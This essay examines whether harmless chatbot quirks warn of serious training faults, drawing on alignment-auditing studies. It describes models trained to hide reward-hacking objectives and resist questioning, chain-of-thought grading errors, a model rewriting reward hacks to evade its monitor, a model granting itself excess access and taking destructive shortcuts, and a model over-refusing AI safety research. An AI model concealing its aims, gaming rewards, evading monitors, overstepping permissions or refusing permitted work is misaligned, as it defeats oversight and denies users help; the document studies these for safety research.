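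*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes the training and reports a replication of a version of it on Llama 3.3 70B. The original model first learned from synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. These biases included preferences for chocolate in recipes, film recommendations, needless decimal places and reminders to vote. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to exploit the biases and hide why it did so. Hiding the reason was itself a way to exploit them, because one supposed bias was a strong preference against answers that admit to flaws in training.

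The trainers held back five biases, which the model read about but never practised exploiting. A model that had learned only separate habits would be unlikely to exploit those five, whereas one pursuing high scores would. The replicated model exploited them more after the later training, which suggests that a single objective caused many of its quirks.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams discovered the objective. A team can play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AI agents can replay the game, so they provide better evidence about which methods work. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes agents that could talk to the model, inspect its internal features and search its training data by meaning. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early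 guesses, and the success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic pooled the findings of many agents. Inspecting the internal features and searching the data were key to winning. Both rates may be too high for other cases, because Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game.

Questioning the model was much less productive. Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message, in case it had learned to conceal its biases only when writing as the assistant. This revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Having it continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Neither method worked on the replicated model after it was trained to resist questioning.

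Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then looked inside the replicated model and found one feature that was active when the model added decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote, and also when it read the original documents. This suggests that the behaviors share a cause. But the feature also responded to chemistry and technology, and it is unclear whether finding it would have led an auditor to the objective.

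Even a successful diagnosis can contain errors. Anthropic published a successful agent's report that attributes more than 139 behaviours to the objective, including promoting bottled water and adding chocolate to savoury dishes. The documents describe only 52 biases, so the rest must be duplicates, new habits or mistakes.

### Later tests with planted quirks

AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia and a tone that becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. They made four versions of each by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

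| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's turn, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Summaries of staged test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Some tools made the investigator less successful. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads. The success rate also depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

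The investigator sometimes misinterpreted the evidence it had. For example, summaries of conversations with the peppy model described its rising enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, instead train models to report their own habits. They plant known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then train a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. With this add-on, the investigator succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but the AuditBench figure for text continuation is 58.0%, which would make the lead very small. On the replicated auditing-game model, the add-on brought out 16 of the 52 habits, compared with two without it, but never the objective behind them.

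These success rates may not carry over to natural quirks. A behaviour planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than a habit that emerges from a long and varied training run. On the other hand, a natural quirk may be easier to find if the model was not trained to deny it, and ChatGPT was not trained to deny that it liked goblins.

### Searching for faults through users' moods

An auditor in these games knows that there is something to find. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses the reactions of ChatGPT's users to find faults that nobody suspects. Language models search past conversations for ones in which the user's mood worsens, assess whether something ChatGPT did might be the reason, and group the faults they find by theme. OpenAI analyses only conversations from users whose settings allow it.

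Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. In one conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue, a habit that would not show up if each reply were scored separately.

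Searching conversations in which the user's mood worsens is more efficient if they are twice as likely to contain a fault, but most faults may still be in the other conversations. Suppose mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and 4% of these contain a fault, compared with 2% of the rest. The conversations with worsening moods would then contain only about 18% of all faults. The method is also badly suited to faults that people enjoy. GPT-4o's flattery might have improved many users' moods, and occasional mentions of goblins probably did too.

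A worsening mood can have causes other than the chatbot. Some users were frustrated because they kept failing to bypass a content filter, and others may have had a bad day. The judges can misread these cases, although they are improving. On conversations labelled by human experts, GPT-5 was better than o3 at finding real faults without raising false alarms, and o3 was better than o1. Without being told what to expect, the judges also detected known differences between models, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o.

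### Why outsiders seldom find the cause

People outside a company can estimate fairly well how often a model misbehaves, which is the first part of a diagnosis. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. For three recent models, the estimated rates of bad behaviour were on average within roughly a factor of three of the rates in OpenAI's private data. The test also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate. Companies usually hide their models' reasoning text from outsiders, but hiding it from the judge raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The estimates were much worse for behaviours connected with agentic work, which is rare in old chats.

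An outsider can show that a habit exists, roughly how common it is, and when it appeared if the older version of the model is still available. Finding the cause requires the reward scores, rollouts, training data and versions saved during training, which companies rarely publish. Open weights make it easier to compare versions, but they aren't enough to separate the possible causes. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method for separating the effects of new data from those of other changes in a model, but the method requires the same model at two points in training and the datasets used.

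Someone outside OpenAI who noticed a GPT model answering Croatian prompts in English could have counted how often it happened and published the results. But only OpenAI could have checked whether a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gave Croatian answers lower scores, or retrained the model without that reward to see whether the behavior stopped.

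## Whether a harmless quirk is a warning of something worse

People outside a company can often see a quirk but seldom find its cause. They may still treat the quirk itself as evidence. Coal miners used to take canaries underground because carbon monoxide overcame the birds before it harmed people, and some commentators see odd habits in chatbots as a similar warning. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

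1. Harmless quirks and serious faults come from the same training process.
2. Whatever let a quirk reach the public could let a serious fault through as well.
3. Quirks are easier to see than serious faults.
4. A quirk is therefore a reason to look for hidden effects of training.

Christoph Riedl, a professor of computer science at Northeastern University, comes close to arguing that a harmless quirk is a warning of something worse in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026). He describes AI development as a "pressure cooker" in which companies have complicated training processes and too little capacity for testing. A company may commit a whole data centre to a training run and discover an unwanted habit only months later. He says "we're lucky if it's goblins" and not white supremacy or information on chemical weapons.

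*The goblins are the paperclips*, an online essay, adds that people noticed the habit only because it involved a single noun. It predicts that most side effects of rewards will be harder to spot, such as a change in how often a model uses its tools or in how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The Decoder's headline refers to "a deeper problem in AI training", but the article barely argues that there is one. OpenAI concludes, more mildly, that reward signals can shape behaviour in unexpected ways and that its researchers need to be able to investigate odd behaviour quickly.

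### How far the premises hold

The first premise is trivially true if "training process" means training as a whole, because training produces nearly everything a language model does, including its good behaviour. A quirk is evidence of a serious fault only if the two share a narrower cause, such as one reward signal or one dataset. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is a real example, because the reward that led the chatbot to say needless goodbyes also gave low scores to justified refusals. In Anthropic's auditing game, a model's silly habits all served one hidden objective, but the researchers had deliberately trained the model to have it. OpenAI's account of the Nerdy reward mentions no serious effect alongside the model's references to goblins.

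Northeastern Global News and Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) compare the goblins to the time Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification". If that is right, Grok's answers were not a side effect of training, so they are poor evidence of what a badly designed reward might do.

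The second premise depends on why nobody stopped the quirk. OpenAI knew about the goblins in November 2025 and did not find them especially alarming. Later models kept mentioning goblins partly because nobody minded enough to prevent it, and a company would presumably react differently to signs of deception. But OpenAI writes that the goblins, unlike most bugs, did not show up as a falling test score or a spike in a training metric. A serious fault could escape notice in the same way. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, and the same would have been true for a serious fault whose cause took as long to find.

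The third premise holds for goblins only if someone tests the right personalities. Northeastern Global News reproduces OpenAI's figures for the change in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Mentions rose by 3,881% in the Nerdy personality, 737% in Quirky and 453% in Cynical, but barely changed or fell slightly in Professional and Efficient. Someone who tested only the Professional personality would have seen no warning. The rise also varied much more across personalities than the one OpenAI tracked during training, so other differences between the two releases or their users probably contributed.

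Anthropic, by contrast, says in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that the most concerning kinds of misalignment would, at current levels of capability, leave detectable signs in the training data. If so, a developer can look for these faults directly and has less need of harmless quirks as a warning. Anthropic tested part of its monitoring system on realistic examples of reward hacking and reliably caught about 90% of them. The examples it missed included a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. This serious fault looks much like ordinary good work, so it supports the third premise.

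### Hits, false alarms and misses

GPT-4o's testers felt that the model was slightly off, and they were right, because it turned out to be sycophantic. But the change in tone they noticed was probably part of the sycophancy. This case shows that a mild symptom can be a sign of a worse form of the same fault, whereas the canary argument depends on a quirk being a sign of a different fault.

Anthropic had a similar warning with Mythos Preview. Its monitors found some reward hacking during training, but it was unclear how this would carry over to real use. Once employees began using the model, it sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the model was when it first deployed it internally.

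A fault in the system that ran the model caused ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024, so the gibberish was not a sign of a problem in training. The same was true of most of the illegible reasoning from DeepSeek's R1.

A serious training effect may exist without any quirk that points to it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports a possible example. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, indicated that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this in its reasoning text, so someone reading only that text would not have known.

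### When graders saw the reasoning text

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed another training error it had initially missed. In some reinforcement learning runs, the language models that graded rollouts could see the model's reasoning text. Developers read this text for signs of misconduct, and they try to keep it out of the reward because grading it could teach the model to leave those signs out. OpenAI found the error by scanning earlier runs with an automated system it had built to detect it, not by noticing a quirk.

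Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's report on the error ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). OpenAI shared a draft with Redwood and added information in response to its criticism. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts. OpenAI looked for damage in two ways:

- It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no measurable effect on the rewards.
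- It tracked a score for how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour, which comes from the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. The score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI that the error probably did little harm. It estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. But both checks could have missed a small effect. If two graders that cannot see the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ slightly, the comparison cannot rule out a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning.

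Redwood describes how a rare effect could matter. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader marks down only those. That is 15 rollouts per million, but over a long training run the model might learn to stop mentioning the desire. The monitorability score would not change if the rest of the reasoning stayed the same. Redwood put the chance that the error had suppressed such remarks at about 3%.

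It is hard to say how much training this takes. Redwood guesses that the run may have involved ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning affected 1% of the scores on 1.5% of the tokens, the pressure would still apply to 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI reported experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning text, and all but one had more affected samples than any of the released models had. Redwood found the experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but rare remarks about bad goals might disappear with less training. Redwood also wrote that the public evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

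Anthropic made the same error on a larger scale. According to its risk report, the code computing the reward had access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, and the fault also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether this significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. An earlier fault had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

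That article suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of examples are affected, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The chance is about 78% if 1.5% are affected, and only about 1% if 0.01% are. A developer could also alter the reasoning text in many rollouts without changing the answers, and check whether the scores change. Both checks can find the error without waiting for it to produce an odd habit.

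The same article praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping such pressure off its models' reasoning, and noted that the models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. OpenAI later disclosed that some of the models' training had been faulty. Their frankness had been reassuring, and no visible quirk had revealed the error, but nobody knows whether the error seriously affected the models.

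### How much a quirk should change one's mind

Bayes' theorem shows how much a warning sign is worth. In an invented example, 5% of models have a serious hidden effect of training. Quirks appear in 60% of the affected models and 20% of the unaffected ones. Among 1,000 models, the numbers are:

| | Quirk | No quirk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious hidden effect | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No such effect | 190 | 760 | 950 |
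| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 models with a quirk, 30 have a hidden effect, so seeing a quirk raises the chance of a hidden effect from 5% to about 14%. The absence of a quirk lowers it to 20 in 780, or about 2.6%. A developer who thoroughly investigated only the models with quirks would find one hidden effect for about every seven investigations, compared with one in 20 for models picked at random, but would miss 20 of the 50 affected models.

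Real investigations can also miss hidden effects. In the auditing game, Anthropic's pooled agents found the planted objective 42% of the time. If a search with that success rate finds nothing in a model with a quirk, the chance of a hidden effect falls only from 14% to about 8%, which is still higher than before anyone noticed the quirk.

The result depends on the ratio between the two quirk rates, which is three to one here (60% to 20%). The ratio could easily be smaller. Graphite's study found thousands of words and phrases that GPT-6 Astra overuses, so nearly every model may have some quirk. If 95% of affected models and 90% of unaffected ones had a quirk, seeing one would raise the chance that a model is affected from 5% to only 5.3%. A useful sign would have to be narrower, such as a habit that appears suddenly or spreads outside the context in which training rewarded it.

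Several quirks are not necessarily a stronger warning than one. Two independent quirks, each three times as common in affected models, would raise the chance of a worse problem to about 32%. But "goblin" and "gremlin" are not independent, because the same reward favoured both, so finding the second after the first adds very little evidence.

An experiment could measure how often quirks appear in models with and without serious faults. *Calibrating alignment evals* proposes planting known faults in models and measuring how many a test detects, because a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test catches 60% of faults than if it catches 99%. To apply this approach to quirks, researchers could plant serious faults in some copies of a model, give other copies similar training without the faults, and count the unplanned quirks in both groups. The rates for planted faults might still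 differ from those for faults that arise naturally.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that people remember the funny cases and the disastrous ones. Suppose that, in the invented example, everyone hears about all 30 quirks that accompanied a serious effect but only 38 of the 190 that did not. They would think that 44% of quirks are a bad sign, when the true figure is 14%. *The goblins are the paperclips* replies that selection also works the other way, because side effects without a memorable word attached never become news. That is a good reason to think that side effects are common, but not that a funny one usually accompanies a serious one. Companies could settle this by recording every quirk they investigate, including those that lead nowhere.

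Another objection is that a verbal tic is poor evidence of a model's goals, but ordinary behaviour can be poor evidence too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that earned rewards for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, which became apparent only when the coin was moved.

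*The goblins are the paperclips* replies that a reward can have harmful effects without a model having any goals. Its title refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can into them. The economist Joshua Gans has argued that such an AI would restrain itself, because gaining enough power would mean creating a more capable agent that it might not be able to control. The essay's response is that the goblins spread through shared weights and reused training data, without any such strategy. This is correct about how the habit spread, but Bostrom's catastrophe also requires autonomous goals, as the essay acknowledges. The goblins are therefore evidence that a reward's effects can spread beyond their intended context, but not evidence that ChatGPT has goals.

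Several quirks together can be better evidence of a goal than a single one, as with the five held-back biases in the replicated auditing game. An auditor who finds several seemingly unrelated quirks can ask whether one motive would produce them all, and then test for another habit that the motive would produce but nobody has looked for yet.

A third objection is that people fit explanations to a quirk after they have seen it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written the day after the goblin instruction drew attention online, shows how easily such explanations can go wrong. Its author asked five GPT models, ten times each, what they would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. Only two of the 50 answers mentioned goblins, and neither came from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The author took this and similar tests as evidence that the habit did not come from training on human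 feedback, and slightly favoured the idea that coding personas bring it out. But OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used in training.

The tests were far too small to rule that out. If 1% of a model's answers mention goblins, a sample of ten answers will contain no mention of them about 90% of the time. Readers of the post had other theories. One wondered whether a tester had failed to recognise "gremlin" as an old engineering term for a mysterious fault, and another blamed a corrupted software environment in Codex. Both theories fit what people knew at the time.

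A better test of an explanation is whether it predicts something new. If the Nerdy reward favoured whimsy in general, for example, it may have made the model more playful with people who are upset. A developer could write down that prediction, then compare the model before and after the training. The order matters because an investigator who searches hard enough will find something wrong with any model and may blame it on the quirk.

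### What is lost when the symptom goes

A model may have no quirks because its developer removed them. In the invented example, suppose developers remove five out of every six quirks without affecting anything else. Quirks then appear in 10% of affected models and about 3% of unaffected ones. A quirk that remains is as strong a warning as before, but finding none lowers the chance of a hidden effect from 5% to only 4.7%, instead of to 2.6%. Redwood makes the related point, in its article on Anthropic, that training puts general pressure on a model to look good, which can make a problem hard to notice while it continues to do harm.

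A system prompt instruction is the quickest way to suppress a quirk, but any hidden effect of the same training would remain in the weights. Deleting affected examples from the training data has a longer-lasting effect, but if the reward favours whimsy in general, filtering out "goblin" removes only the most visible sign of it. OpenAI also removed the reward signal, so this concern applies less to the models it trained afterwards.

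Training a model directly against a warning sign can be worse. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* explains why with a story about finding a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a phrase. The first person who can do it probably speaks French. But if a poster one street earlier offers a million pounds for the translation, people look it up before they arrive, and a correct answer no longer shows that someone speaks French. In the same way, training against a quirk rewards any change that makes the quirk disappear, whether or not that change removes the cause.

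The post recommends using the sign to check finished models instead. If developers discard models that fail and try a different training method, the models have no chance to learn how to pass. The test must still be reasonably good. If only 1% of candidate models are aligned, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as the rest, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect signs of alignment. On this view, developers should use some signs in training and hold others back. For instance, they could train away an annoying verbal habit but keep separate measures of deception out of training.

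Anthropic's risk report suggests how quickly a warning sign can disappear. The company took examples of reward hacking that its monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to make them harder to detect. After one rewrite, the monitor caught them less often, but still often enough to rate every one as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the examples fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against the monitor. A company that did would create similar pressure to evade detection.

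Anthropic tries to find the cause of its subtler alignment problems before fixing them. One of its models refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic found that certain stylistic features of the prompts were triggering the refusals, and traced this to an imbalance between datasets meant to teach safe behaviour. It corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests, although training the model to accept them would have removed the symptom. It has left some other behaviours alone, including whistleblowing, because it has not yet studied their causes closely enough.

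Users should not have to put up with a model's talk of goblins while its developer looks for the cause. The developer can suppress the quirk with an instruction and keep counting how often it appears in test runs without that instruction, to see whether it becomes more or less common. Outsiders could run the same test on GPT-5.5, because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin ban.
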